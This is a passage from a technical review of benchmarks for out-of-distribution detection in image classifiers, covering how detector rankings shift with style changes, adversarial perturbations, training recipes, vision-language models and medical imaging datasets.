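*ImageNet-FS-X*, a 2025 benchmark, gave a more reassuring result. It adds images with a changed appearance to ImageNet-X, which takes both its ID and OOD classes from ImageNet-1K. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* reports results for nine CLIP-based detectors. All nine did worse on ImageNet-FS-X than on ImageNet-X, but their order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation).

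One reason is the construction. In the full-spectrum tests of Guglielmo and Masana, the extra images with a changed appearance are all on the ID side. ImageNet-FS-X adds them to both sides, so about half of its ID images and half of its OOD images are paintings, corrupted photographs and the like. AUROC compares pairs, and these fall into four groups of about equal size:

- Both images are ordinary. These are the same pairs as in ImageNet-X.
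- Both have a changed appearance, so style favours neither side.
- Only the ID image has changed, which hurts a detector that reacts to style.
- Only the OOD image has changed, which helps such a detector.

A detector's sensitivity to style therefore partly cancels out in ImageNet-FS-X, which makes the benchmark a cleaner test of whether the detector recognises new classes despite their style. It is a poor test of how the detector would perform if only the familiar images changed, for instance because the operator bought a new camera.

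The other reason is the size of the gaps between detectors' scores. A change in the mixture reverses the order of two detectors when the leader's score falls more than the other's and the difference is larger than the original lead. The next table compares the three tests, each with nine detectors. It leaves out Mahalanobis, whose standard scores are far below the others'.

| Test | Gap between best and worst before the change (points) | Points lost by each detector | Rank correlation |
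|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-X to ImageNet-FS-X | 13.5 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-1K, standard to full-spectrum | 8.1 | 12.4 to 17.4 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-200, standard to full-spectrum | 4.3 | 21.8 to 28.6 | 0.35 |

The CLIP detectors' scores started far apart and fell by similar amounts, so most of the detectors kept their ranks. On ImageNet-200, nine detectors started within 4.3 points of each other, but their losses differed by nearly seven points. A different mixture of threats is most likely to overturn small leads like these.

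The same CLIP detectors ranked in a different order on Wilds-FS-X, the study's third benchmark, which uses photographs from wildlife cameras (iWildCam) and satellite images of buildings and land (FMoW). The changes in appearance occur naturally, because some of the wildlife photographs come from cameras in new places and some of the satellite images come from different years.

NegPrompt, which learns descriptions of what each class is not, scored highest of the nine detectors on ImageNet-X (81.0%) and ImageNet-FS-X (75.1%) but lowest on the wildlife photographs (57.6%). NegLabel, which gives CLIP extra labels that stand for unfamiliar things, was eighth on ImageNet-X and first on the wildlife photographs (78.7%). The rank correlation between ImageNet-X and the wildlife photographs is −0.43. Between ImageNet-X and the satellite images it is 0.62, but all nine detectors scored between 51% and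 56% on the satellite images, so their order there means little.

The wildlife test also has different classes, and its OOD side includes frames with no animal, so the new cameras may not have caused the reversal. The study doesn't give separate detection scores for familiar and new camera locations, which would be needed to tell these causes apart. The finding that rankings hold up when appearance changes is therefore supported for ImageNet classes with matching changes on both sides, but has little support beyond that.

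### Attacks that mislead the confidence score

Attacks can reverse a ranking even when they are rare. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared MSP with a score based on whether a prediction survives small changes to the image. They rotate the image by two degrees, make it slightly brighter, add faint noise, raise the contrast, blur it a little and compress it. The consistency score is

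$$\text{CS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{LS} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-\text{CD}),$$

where LS is the share of the six changes that leave the label the same and CD is the average change in the top softmax probability. If five of the six leave the label alone and the top probability moves by 0.10 on average, CS is about 0.87.

On clean images, CS was worse than MSP at finding the classifier's mistakes. For networks pretrained on ImageNet with a new last layer, the average AUROC was 0.819 for CS and 0.876 for MSP. For 14 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the gap was only 0.016, with MSP at 0.920. CS also has to run the network seven times per image, and in practice took 8 to 15 times as long.

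Kalita and Singh explain why the extra runs add so little. Let $\gamma$ be the margin, the difference between the two largest logits of the clean image, and let $\Delta$ be the change in the logits that an alteration causes. The label can flip only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert.$$

The margin is already known from the first run, so consistency adds information only if right and wrong predictions with the same margin move by different amounts. On clean images, the size of the movement at a fixed margin predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, close to chance.

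An attack breaks this pattern because it can make the classifier confident in a wrong answer. Kalita and Singh mixed clean and attacked images and measured how well each score separated them on the 14 CIFAR-10 networks. At the weakest attack strength, CS had an AUROC of 0.83 and MSP had 0.37. MSP fell below chance because the attacked images tended to get more confident predictions than the clean ones. Kalita and Singh had predicted before running the experiment that CS would do better.

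If a detector has to catch both ordinary mistakes and attacked images, CS has a higher weighted average than MSP once attacked images make up more than about 3% of the images it has to catch. This figure is approximate because the comparison group for ordinary mistakes contains only correctly classified images, while the one for attacks contains all clean images.

CS also beat the margin on images with added noise, where the classifier's confidence is again misleading. The gain didn't extend to kinds of change that weren't used to fit the detector, so it can't be relied on when the mixture is unknown.

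The 3% figure also rests on the assumption that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. The weighted average treats $\text{AUROC}_i$ as fixed, which is reasonable for snow or a new species, but an attacker can adapt to the detector. Kalita and Singh found that an attacker who also aims for stable predictions can get past the consistency check, although far fewer of these attacks fool the classifier. Their study suggests that the check makes attacks harder, but the AUROC of 0.83 is a poor guide to how often it would stop an attacker who had studied it.

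### Nobody has measured the real proportions

None of these studies measured how often each threat occurs in a working system. BROAD covers a wider range of unexpected inputs than the usual benchmarks, and Guille-Escuret and colleagues describe that range as more realistic, but they chose the proportions themselves. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that the amounts of ID and OOD data can influence their results. The wildlife photographs in Wilds-FS-X come closest to real conditions because the changes between cameras are natural, but the researchers drew the "unknown" species at random from the ones in the dataset.

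To choose between E and F, an operator only needs to know whether new classes make up more or less than two-thirds of the problem images. Suppose somebody labels 200 problem images and 110 of them, or 55%, show new classes. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 62%, which is entirely below two-thirds, so the operator can choose F. Finding the 200 images takes far more work than labelling them, because if one image in a hundred is a problem, somebody has to look through about 20,000.

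Looking only at the images that the current detector rejects would distort the estimate, though it would be quicker. E misses many corrupted images, so they would be under-represented among its rejections, and new classes would seem more common than they are. An operator who already used E could then conclude from its rejections that E was the right choice.

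## Why rankings change with the classifier and the image domain

Changing the classifier can change a detector's rank even when the test images stay the same. Most post-hoc detectors compute their scores from the classifier's logits or activations, which depend on how it was trained. For example, ReAct caps unusually large activations, which helps little if the classifier was trained in a way that keeps OOD images from producing them. A benchmark result therefore applies to a detector paired with a particular classifier, and a ranking from OpenOOD's single ImageNet-1K network may not hold for another network.

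### Fifty-six ways to train one network

Krumpl and colleagues measured how much the classifier matters by varying only the training of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet-1K. One network follows the original recipe. Fifteen use adversarial training, which shows the network images altered to fool it so that it learns to resist them. Another 22 are trained on altered photographs, for instance distorted or blended ones. Seven first learn general features by comparing images with one another, ten follow newer recipes designed for accuracy, and one keeps some of its filters random.

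They ran 21 detectors on each classifier and retuned the detectors each time, so a poor result isn't simply due to settings meant for another network. The OOD images came from eight sets in the near, far, extreme and synthetic groups described earlier.

The table shows eight of the classifiers, with AUROC averaged over all detectors and OOD sets. SupCon trains the network to place images of the same class close together. MixUp blends pairs of images and their labels, while AugMix combines several distorted copies of one image. The last two rows show training recipes from popular software libraries. TorchVision 2 uses both MixUp and CutMix, among other techniques.

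| Training | Accuracy (%) | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial training | 63.9 | 80.3 |
| Milder adversarial training | 73.2 | 87.5 |
| SupCon | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| MixUp | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 89.7 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 79.7 |
| timm A2 | 79.9 | 86.7 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 74.3 |

Accuracy and AUROC were almost uncorrelated across all 56 classifiers, with a rank correlation of 0.04. Up to the original recipe's accuracy of 76.2%, more accurate classifiers tended to have a higher AUROC, with a correlation of 0.38. Above that accuracy, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08.

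Krumpl and colleagues describe this as a rise followed by a fall. The fall is clear for some training recipes, such as TorchVision 2, but a correlation of −0.08 is too weak to show that higher accuracy generally harms detection. The kind of training matters more than accuracy. SupCon and AugMix have almost the same accuracy, yet their average AUROC differs by more than ten points.

The pattern also varies between detectors. As accuracy rose towards 76%, MSP improved steeply and KNN only modestly. Above 76%, SCALE and ReAct declined sharply, Gram barely declined and KLM did not decline.

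Calibration, meaning how well a classifier's stated confidence matches its accuracy, was not a much better predictor of AUROC. Calibration error had a correlation of −0.17 with AUROC, almost entirely because of the adversarially trained networks.

### What the newer recipes do to the features

To find out why detection got worse, Krumpl and colleagues compared the activations of four networks: the original, MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2. The activations became more compressed in that order, varying less from image to image, using fewer independent directions and shrinking in overall size. The share of activations close to zero was more than a hundred times as large with TorchVision 2 as in the original network.

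The next table gives the FPR95, in per cent, of two detectors on these networks, with iNaturalist as the OOD set.

| Training | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| MixUp | 57.7 | 40.5 |
| CutMix | 70.9 | 58.5 |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5 | 88.6 |

ReAct is clearly better than the maximum logit on the first three networks and clearly worse on the fourth. Someone who chose ReAct based on results from the original network and then deployed the most accurate classifier would have picked the worse detector.

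The maximum logit performs worse because its values for ID and OOD images move closer together. ReAct depends on a more specific pattern of activations. In the original network, the average activation is nearly the same across units for ID images, but lower and more variable for OOD images. Capping the high values removes much of what makes an OOD image score like an ID image. The newer training recipes gradually change this pattern, so the cap no longer helps.

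KNN, Gram and relative Mahalanobis held up better. They use distances or correlations between activations, which depend less on how large any single activation is.

### Specialists and steadier detectors

Krumpl and colleagues then divided the variation in AUROC among its sources. The OOD category (near, far, extreme or synthetic) accounted for 34%, the classifier alone for 10% and the detector alone for 7%. A detector's advantage also depended on which classifier it was paired with. This interaction accounted for 21%, more than the separate effects of classifier and detector combined.

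These shares depend on which tests are included, but the interaction's share was substantial in every case. When the researchers left out the near-OOD sets, on which nearly every detector struggles, the interaction's share rose to about a third and the OOD category's fell to about 7%. When they left out any other category, the interaction's share stayed between 16% and 23%.

SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 classifiers, but that rank was 5.15 out of 21, so several other detectors often beat it. SCALE, ReAct and ASH did best or nearly best on the original recipe, but their results varied widely on the others. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that such methods became adapted to the original recipe because researchers developed and tested them on it.

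Gram's average rank was 6.54, slightly worse than SCALE's, but its scores varied less. Its AUROC averaged only 1.7 points lower on classifiers trained with other recipes than on the one trained with the original recipe. The drop was 2.2 points for fDBD, which measures how far an image's activations lie from the boundaries between classes. The researchers still consider the leading detectors on established benchmarks a reasonable choice for a standard ResNet-50. For a classifier with heavier regularisation, they recommend a method whose scores vary less, or a separate test.

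Gram may be steady partly because it uses early layers as well as late ones. The choice of recipe often mattered most on the extreme and synthetic images, which ought to be easy to recognise. A network's last layers may discard the simple visual information that distinguishes a handwritten digit from a photograph, while its early layers still contain it.

Rankings can change even when the training recipe stays the same. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) found in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* that details such as the random seed and the split between training and test images can alter detectors' results and rankings while barely changing the classifier's accuracy. Each of the 56 classifiers comes from a single training run, so some of the differences between recipes may be due to variation between runs.

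### Familiar images that the classifier gets wrong

A classifier's mistakes on ID images also affect OOD scores. Krumpl and colleagues split the ID images into those each classifier got right and those it got wrong, then measured how well the detectors separated each group from OOD images. The table gives average AUROC in per cent.

| Detector | Right ID images against OOD | Wrong ID images against OOD | Right against wrong ID images |
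|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7 | 67.7 | 84.8 |
| KNN | 89.1 | 84.0 | 63.2 |
| Gram | 89.7 | 89.7 | 50.0 |

Of the three methods, MSP is the best at separating OOD images from correctly classified ID images and by far the worst at separating them from misclassified ones. It gives both misclassified ID images and OOD images low confidence, so it often fails to distinguish them. Gram responds to correctly classified and misclassified ID images in the same way. Which behaviour is better depends on whether the operator wants to catch wrong predictions or OOD images.

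The split also shows one way in which accuracy affects AUROC. If a classifier gets a share $a$ of the ID images right, then

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}.$$

By the figures in the table, raising the classifier's accuracy from 55% to 76% would raise MSP's AUROC from 80.4% to 85.2%, even if each method's performance on each group stayed the same. KNN's AUROC would rise by only about one point, and Gram's would not change. MSP would overtake KNN only at an accuracy above 91%, so their ranking could change just because the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

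Label noise, meaning wrong labels among the training images, is a common cause of such mistakes. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund studied its effect in *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024) and found that more accurate classifiers also supported better OOD detection on small-image benchmarks. Krumpl and colleagues report that this relationship came almost entirely from the correctly classified images. The label-noise study's explanation was that detectors separate correct predictions from OOD images but confuse the classifier's mistakes with OOD images.

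Results from the 56 ImageNet classifiers support only part of this explanation. AUROC was about ten points lower on misclassified images, and logit-based scores had the largest gap. But with the original recipe, every detector still separated misclassified ID images from OOD images better than chance, so the detectors were doing more than finding mistakes. Within each group, AUROC also rose and then fell as accuracy increased. The formula alone can't explain the decline, since it predicts that MSP would gain another point between 76% and 81% accuracy. The compressed activations explain the decline better.

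### Whether more accurate classifiers detect better

Other researchers have found a clearer benefit from accuracy. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition*, reported a significant positive correlation between a classifier's accuracy on known classes and its ability to recognise unknown ones. Galil and colleagues also found that more accurate networks tended to detect OOD images better when MSP was the score. If this held generally, an operator could improve detection by installing the most accurate classifier, without changing the detector.

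Krumpl and colleagues argue that the studies looked at different parts of the same relationship between accuracy and detection. The label-noise study mostly covered classifiers at or below the accuracy of the standard recipe, a range where Krumpl and colleagues also found a positive correlation. Vaze and colleagues and Galil and colleagues compared many network designs using MSP or a few other scores. A more accurate network in such a comparison may also be larger or have a different structure, so the better detection may not come from accuracy itself. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) later found a negative correlation on large datasets, but they tested a narrow set of models and were studying training with extra outlier images.

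This is a reasonable account of why the results differ, but it doesn't make the earlier findings wrong. A correlation across network designs could still help an operator choose between a small network and a large one, whether accuracy or size causes the better detection. It would be less useful to an operator who keeps the same design and wants to know whether a newer training recipe will improve detection, which is the question the 56 classifiers address.

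The positive correlation between accuracy and detection performance up to 76% accuracy may come from weaker adversarial training as much as from higher accuracy. Most of the classifiers below 76% were trained adversarially, which lowers accuracy and also reduces the gaps between logits.

### Other network designs

By testing only ResNet-50, Krumpl and colleagues isolated the effect of training, but this is also the main limit of their study. In a small check, four ViTs were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detecting OOD images. KNN, Gram and relative Mahalanobis again performed well, while methods that reshape activations got much worse. Four networks are too few to estimate how strongly ViTs and detectors interact.

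In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) used two network designs to compare a wider range of conditions. They trained VGG-13, an older convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained ViT. The ID sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They used distances in CLIP's feature space to sort the OOD sets into near, middle and far groups.

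Their main measures were AURC and its proposed replacement, AUGRC. Since small differences in such measures can be due to chance, they ranked the detectors across many tests and looked for groups whose ranks did not differ significantly from the best. This table lists some detectors that often appeared in those groups.

| Task | VGG-13 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Finding mistakes on ID images | MSP, GEN | MSP, GEN |
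| Finding near-OOD images | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, KPCA |
| Finding more distant OOD images | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, KPCA |

GEN scores an image based on the spread of its softmax probabilities. NNGuide combines a confidence score with similarity to nearby training images, and CTM compares an image with typical features of each class. KPCA measures how well the main patterns in the training activations can reproduce the new image's activations.

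The same kind of score worked well on both networks for finding ordinary mistakes, but the best scores for finding OOD images differed between the networks. CTM was among the best on VGG-13, particularly with the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, but contributed less on the ViT. GradNorm did better on the ViT than on VGG-13. Long and colleagues had found that GradNorm barely responded to changes in subject on a ResNet-50, so its results on one network are a poor guide to its value on another.

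The number of classes also affected whether combining 50 runs of the network, each with random units switched off, helped. With ten classes, it raised the AUGRC for ordinary mistakes (lower is better) from 3.9 to 4.5. With the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, it lowered the AUGRC from 97.1 to 91.4. Each figure is for the best method available with or without the repeated runs, so the training method sometimes changed too.

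Claros Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the features a network learns matter more for OOD detection than how sophisticated the scoring rule is. Their results support the importance of features but don't show why the two networks' features differed, because the ViT and VGG-13 differ in both architecture and training. The ViT started from a large pretrained model, while VGG-13 learned only from the benchmark's training images. The researchers also didn't fully check whether the ViT had seen the supposedly unknown categories during pretraining.

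### Zero-shot detectors on 17 image collections

Changing the familiar images can also reverse a ranking, even if the network stays the same. Vision-language models such as CLIP make this easy to test because they can classify images into a new set of classes without training on labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a robin", and the similarity between the phrase's features and the image's features is the logit for that class. A zero-shot OOD detector uses the same similarities to determine whether any of the names fits the image.

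De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested seven such detectors on CLIP with 17 ID datasets. The seven were MSP, the maximum logit, energy, Mahalanobis and three detectors made for vision-language models: MCM, GL-MCM and NegLabel. MCM is a version of MSP that uses a much flatter softmax. GL-MCM adds the best match from any part of the image. NegLabel takes its extra labels from WordNet.

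The next table gives FPR95 (the more common definition, in per cent) for six of the ID sets. The last two rows cover 16 sets, excluding a texture dataset because its textures also appeared among its OOD images.

| ID set | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | MCM | GL-MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 68 | 75 | 97 | 61 | 51 | 96 | 47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87 | 65 | 78 | 83 | 68 | 39 | 89 |
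| CUB-200 (birds) | 77 | 2 | 21 | 23 | 47 | 2 | 2 |
| MNIST | 35 | 24 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 70 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98 | 61 | 22 | 98 | 88 | 0 | 38 |
| Infograph (information graphics) | 90 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 86 | 81 | 49 |
| Mean | 63.7 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 34.9 | 36.5 |
| Worst | 98 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 96 | 89 |

Each of the seven detectors accepted more than 80% of OOD images for at least one ID set. NegLabel was the best on ImageNet-1K and the worst on both CIFAR-100 and MNIST. Mahalanobis had the lowest average acceptance rate, yet it accepted 96% of OOD images on ImageNet-1K. Someone who used the ImageNet-1K results to choose a detector for satellite images would have ruled out Mahalanobis, although it accepted almost no OOD images when the ID set was satellite images.

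The absolute figures call for some caution. For most ID sets, De la Jara and colleagues reused the OOD images from OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark without checking them against the new class names, so some may belong to ID classes. When the ID images are drawings or graphics, the OOD images are mostly photographs, so they differ in style as well as subject. The researchers call these cases stress tests and don't claim that they measure only the recognition of new classes.

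The best detector also depended on the vision-language model. In a separate comparison, the researchers tested five detectors (all but Mahalanobis and NegLabel) on CLIP, SigLIP2 and PE-Core. The best one changed with the model for seven of 13 ID sets, counting several drawing and photograph styles as one set. On the texture dataset, for example, the maximum logit did best with CLIP and PE-Core, but GL-MCM did best with SigLIP2. Most of these changes are unlikely to be due to chance, because in 33 of the 39 combinations of ID set and model, the same detector came first in more than 95% of resamples of the images.

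### Level and sharpness

De la Jara and colleagues explain many of the reversals by separating two kinds of information in the similarities $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K$. The level is $\max_c \ell_c$, the similarity of the best match. The sharpness is $\max_c \ell_c - \bar{\ell}$, the gap between the best match and the mean similarity $\bar{\ell}$ over all $K$ class names.

MCM applies a softmax with temperature $T$:

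$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\max_c \frac{e^{\ell_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}.$$

Like MSP, this score stays the same when every similarity rises by the same amount, so it discards the level.

To see what remains, write each similarity as $\ell_c = \bar{\ell} + \delta_c$, so that the differences $\delta_c$ add up to zero. The factor $e^{\bar{\ell}/T}$ then appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. When $T$ is large compared with the differences, $e^{\delta_c/T}$ is approximately $1+\delta_c/T$, and the denominator adds up to about $K$. This leaves

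$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)\approx \frac{1}{K}+\frac{\max_c \ell_c-\bar{\ell}}{KT}.$$

For a fixed list of classes, MCM therefore ranks images almost entirely by sharpness. In the researchers' main tests, replacing MCM with sharpness changed FPR95 by less than 0.2 points.

Energy keeps the other kind of information. For small differences between similarities,

$$\log\sum_c e^{\ell_c}\approx \log K+\bar{\ell}+\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(\ell),$$

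so it mostly follows the mean similarity, while the maximum logit uses the best match directly.

Four invented images, each compared with three class names, show how this can reverse a ranking. MCM uses a temperature of 1.

| Image | Similarities | Level | Sharpness | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known bird | 0.32, 0.30, 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.017 | 0.339 |
| Plant, with only birds known | 0.20, 0.18, 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.017 | 0.339 |
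| Known object | 0.30, 0.15, 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.103 | 0.369 |
| Unknown object | 0.30, 0.24, 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.043 | 0.348 |

The maximum logit separates the bird from the plant, but MCM gives both the same score. MCM can distinguish the two objects, which the maximum logit can't do.

The invented birds resemble CUB-200, an image dataset of 200 bird species. A photograph of one species probably matches many of the other names fairly well, so no name stands out, whereas a picture of anything else matches them all poorly. On CUB-200, the maximum logit accepted only 2% of OOD images and MCM accepted 23%. ImageNet-1K has a thousand varied classes, and a familiar image usually matches one name much better than the rest. Sharpness is more useful there, and MCM's FPR95 was 61%, compared with 75% for the maximum logit.

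The number of classes also matters. When De la Jara and colleagues tested random subsets of ImageNet classes with the same OOD images, the maximum logit fell further behind MCM as they added classes. Adding classes to a classifier could therefore change which detector is best, even if the camera and images stay the same.

NegLabel fails for a separate reason. It is meant to select WordNet terms that suit the known classes, but the terms it selected for the other ID sets overlapped by about 90% with those for ImageNet. These terms helped on ImageNet-1K, where NegLabel's FPR95 was 13 points lower than MCM's, but its FPR95 was 38 points higher than MCM's on MNIST, where the known classes are handwritten digits.

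### How close the usual foreign images are

Some apparent differences between detectors may come from the images in the benchmark. De la Jara and colleagues checked the four OOD sources that Huang and Li had paired with ImageNet-1K. They split 50,000 ImageNet validation images into two halves, each with 25 images per class. For every image in the second half and 5,000 images from each OOD source, they used CLIP to find the most similar image in the first half.

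A similarity threshold that accepted 95% of the ImageNet images also accepted between 93.7% and 99.3% of the OOD images, depending on their source. By this measure, the supposedly distant OOD images are about as close to ImageNet as its own images are. An igloo photograph from Places is a re-encoded copy of an ImageNet validation image.

The overlap shows that calling these sets far-OOD is misleading if "far" means visually unlike anything in ImageNet. It doesn't show that more than 90% of the OOD images contain known classes, because CLIP can rate two photographs as similar when their subjects differ. The NINCO audit, which checked subjects, found very few known objects in the iNaturalist selection. Detectors can still distinguish many of the OOD images from ImageNet images. On the same four sources, MCM accepted 42.7% of OOD images and NegLabel 26.0%.

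### Combining the two kinds of information

De la Jara and colleagues propose a method, CEG, that adds level and sharpness to an existing detector. It works as follows.

1. Compute the detector's own score, the level and the sharpness for 1,000 familiar images. The last two also take into account how parts of the image match the class names.
2. For a new image, find where each of its three values falls among those of the familiar images, as a percentile.
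3. Use the lowest of the three percentiles as the final score.

An image at the 60th percentile for the original detector, the 45th for level and the 2nd for sharpness would get a score of 2, the lowest of the three, so a good match on one measure can't make up for an unusual value on another.

On ImageNet-1K, ImageNet-200, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, the method reduced MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5% and Mahalanobis's from 40.0% to 21.7%. The average gives equal weight to ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST. The method also narrowed the gap between the best and worst of five detectors that use only the class names and the image, from 29.9 points to 3.3. Replacing level and sharpness with random numbers raised MCM's FPR95 to 54.1%, so the improvement doesn't come just from taking the minimum of several values.

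The researchers had developed the method on smaller samples from these same five datasets. When they applied it unchanged to SigLIP2 and PE-Core, it lowered MCM's average FPR95 on both, but five of the 15 results across the three models got worse. In a later test with nine versions of the three models and three detectors, the method increased FPR95 in 55 of 135 cases, by up to 16 points. An uninformative value can cause these increases by making the method reject an image that the original detector correctly accepted.

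A milder version of the method gives the original detector's percentile two-thirds of the weight. It improved 110 of the 135 cases and never raised FPR95 by more than about one point. But its average gain was 1.5 points, compared with 5.7 for the full method, and the researchers chose the weight after seeing the failures it was meant to prevent.

Neither version can catch an OOD image that looks ordinary by all three measures. With CLIP, the full method still let through more than half of the OOD images for ImageNet-1K, and about 80% or more for the group of drawing and photograph styles. The method also doesn't change the classifier's answers. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on MNIST was only 38%, so most of its answers for MNIST digits would be wrong even if a detector rejected every OOD image.

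De la Jara and colleagues recommend retesting detectors whenever the ID domain or the model changes, and reporting the worst result along with the average. Their 17 ID sets show how far rankings can shift much better than ImageNet alone does. But researchers had already selected and labelled all of these collections, and the lowest worst-case FPR95, NegLabel's 89%, covers only 16 of them. An operator's own images could produce a worse result or a different ranking.

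## Tests closer to use: medical images and landing drones

Researchers in medicine and robotics have tested detectors on images from their own applications. A curated dataset of these images shows whether a detector can handle them, and a simulation of the whole system also shows what happens after an alarm. Only records from a system in use show how often each kind of problem image arrives and what its alarms lead to.

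### Rankings on medical images

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues built *OpenMIBOOD* from 14 curated datasets, grouped into three benchmarks. The MIDOG classifier sorts small crops of tissue slides into dividing cells, lookalikes and neither. The PhaKIR classifier identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and the OASIS-3 classifier distinguishes brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from scans of people without cognitive decline. The near-OOD images include other types of cancer, instruments from other operations, and brains with strokes or tumours.

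The team tested 24 post-hoc detectors. The table shows the near-OOD AUROC (%) of eight of them, next to their near-OOD scores on ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD v1.5.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | Medical average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.2 | 56.0 | 40.2 | 76.5 | 57.6 |
| ReAct | 77.4 | 57.4 | 48.4 | 70.2 | 58.7 |
| Maximum logit | 76.5 | 56.6 | 40.2 | 49.5 | 48.7 |
| MSP | 76.0 | 55.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 53.2 |
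| Energy | 75.9 | 56.9 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| ViM | 72.1 | 62.7 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 80.7 |
| KNN | 71.1 | 61.6 | 55.4 | 97.7 | 71.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4 | 63.2 | 76.5 | 96.2 | 78.6 |

Of the eight detectors, the three weakest on ImageNet-1K are the three strongest on the medical images. The rank correlation between the ImageNet-1K score and the medical average is −0.55. Scores also differ between the medical benchmarks, with three detectors above 96% on OASIS-3 but none reaching 64% on MIDOG.

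Scores based on logits did badly because the classifiers were often more confident about foreign images than about familiar ones. The PhaKIR classifier's top probability averaged 79% when it predicted "grasper" for familiar images and 94% when it predicted the same class for robotic instruments in pig kidney surgery. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that scores based on activations work better on medical images because these images vary less and fall into fewer classes, but they leave testing this to later work.

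The best detector overall was the version of Mahalanobis that uses all layers, with an average of 96.1%. That figure overstates its performance, because the method learned its layer weights from labelled samples of the same near-OOD datasets. It also relied heavily on differences in staining and scanners. Its performance dropped sharply on MIDOG images from the same scanner and laboratory as the training data, which differed mainly in cell type.

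Full-spectrum tests penalise a detector for reacting to a new scanner, but Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to flag such changes, because medical classifiers often have too little training data to cope with them. Such an alarm is useful only if the change makes the classifier's answers worse. The paper's main results don't show whether it does, because they give the classifiers' accuracy only on familiar images.

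### CT scans made with different settings

*CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both how well detectors flagged changed scans and how much the changes harmed the predictions. It also uses curated data, but its task is survival prediction rather than classification. The model uses a CT scan of a patient with head and neck cancer to predict the risk of an event in each of eight time intervals.

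The researchers used scans of 2,366 patients, made between 2005 and 2017, and built the shifts as follows.

1. They chose four scanner settings that the image files record: pixel spacing, exposure time, slice thickness and X-ray tube current.
2. For each setting, they divided the scans by its value and treated the larger group as ID and the smaller as OOD. For slice thickness, 1,614 scans at 2 mm were ID and 752 at 2.5 mm were OOD.
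3. They drew 100 random scans from each group for testing and trained only on ID scans.
4. They repeated this for four outcomes: death, and the cancer's return at its original site, in the surrounding region or elsewhere in the body.

This produced 16 combinations of outcome and shift, each with its own model. The differences between scans are real, unlike blur added by a program, but the groups may also differ in other ways. For example, a hospital might change its scanner and its treatments in the same period.

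The C-index measured accuracy as the share of comparable patient pairs in which the patient with the higher predicted risk has the event sooner. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The C-index was lower on the OOD scans in all 16 combinations, by 0.001 to 0.299.

Most of the usual detectors failed to flag the shifted scans. Averaged over the four shifts, energy had an AUROC between 0.41 and 0.45 for every outcome, which is below chance. It assumes that familiar images produce larger logits, but in these models familiar scans tended to produce more negative ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a simple detector of their own, HazardDev:

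$$\text{HazardDev}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big(h_i(x)-\bar h_i\big).$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the predicted hazard, the probability that the event happens in interval $i$ if it hasn't happened before, and $\bar h_i$ is its average over the training patients. HazardDev had the highest average AUROC for every outcome, but these averages were only between 0.56 and 0.59. Since $\bar h_i$ is the same for everyone, the score ranks patients by their total predicted hazard. A very ill patient scanned with the familiar settings can therefore be rated as further out of distribution than a healthier one scanned with different settings.

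The next table shows four of the 16 combinations.

| Outcome | Changed setting | C-index, ID | C-index, OOD | Drop | AUROC of HazardDev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer elsewhere in the body | Exposure time | 0.891 | 0.592 | 0.299 | 0.646 |
| Cancer at the original site | Exposure time | 0.643 | 0.597 | 0.046 | 0.646 |
| Cancer in the surrounding region | Slice thickness | 0.740 | 0.577 | 0.163 | 0.523 |
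| Death | Slice thickness | 0.658 | 0.657 | 0.001 | 0.542 |

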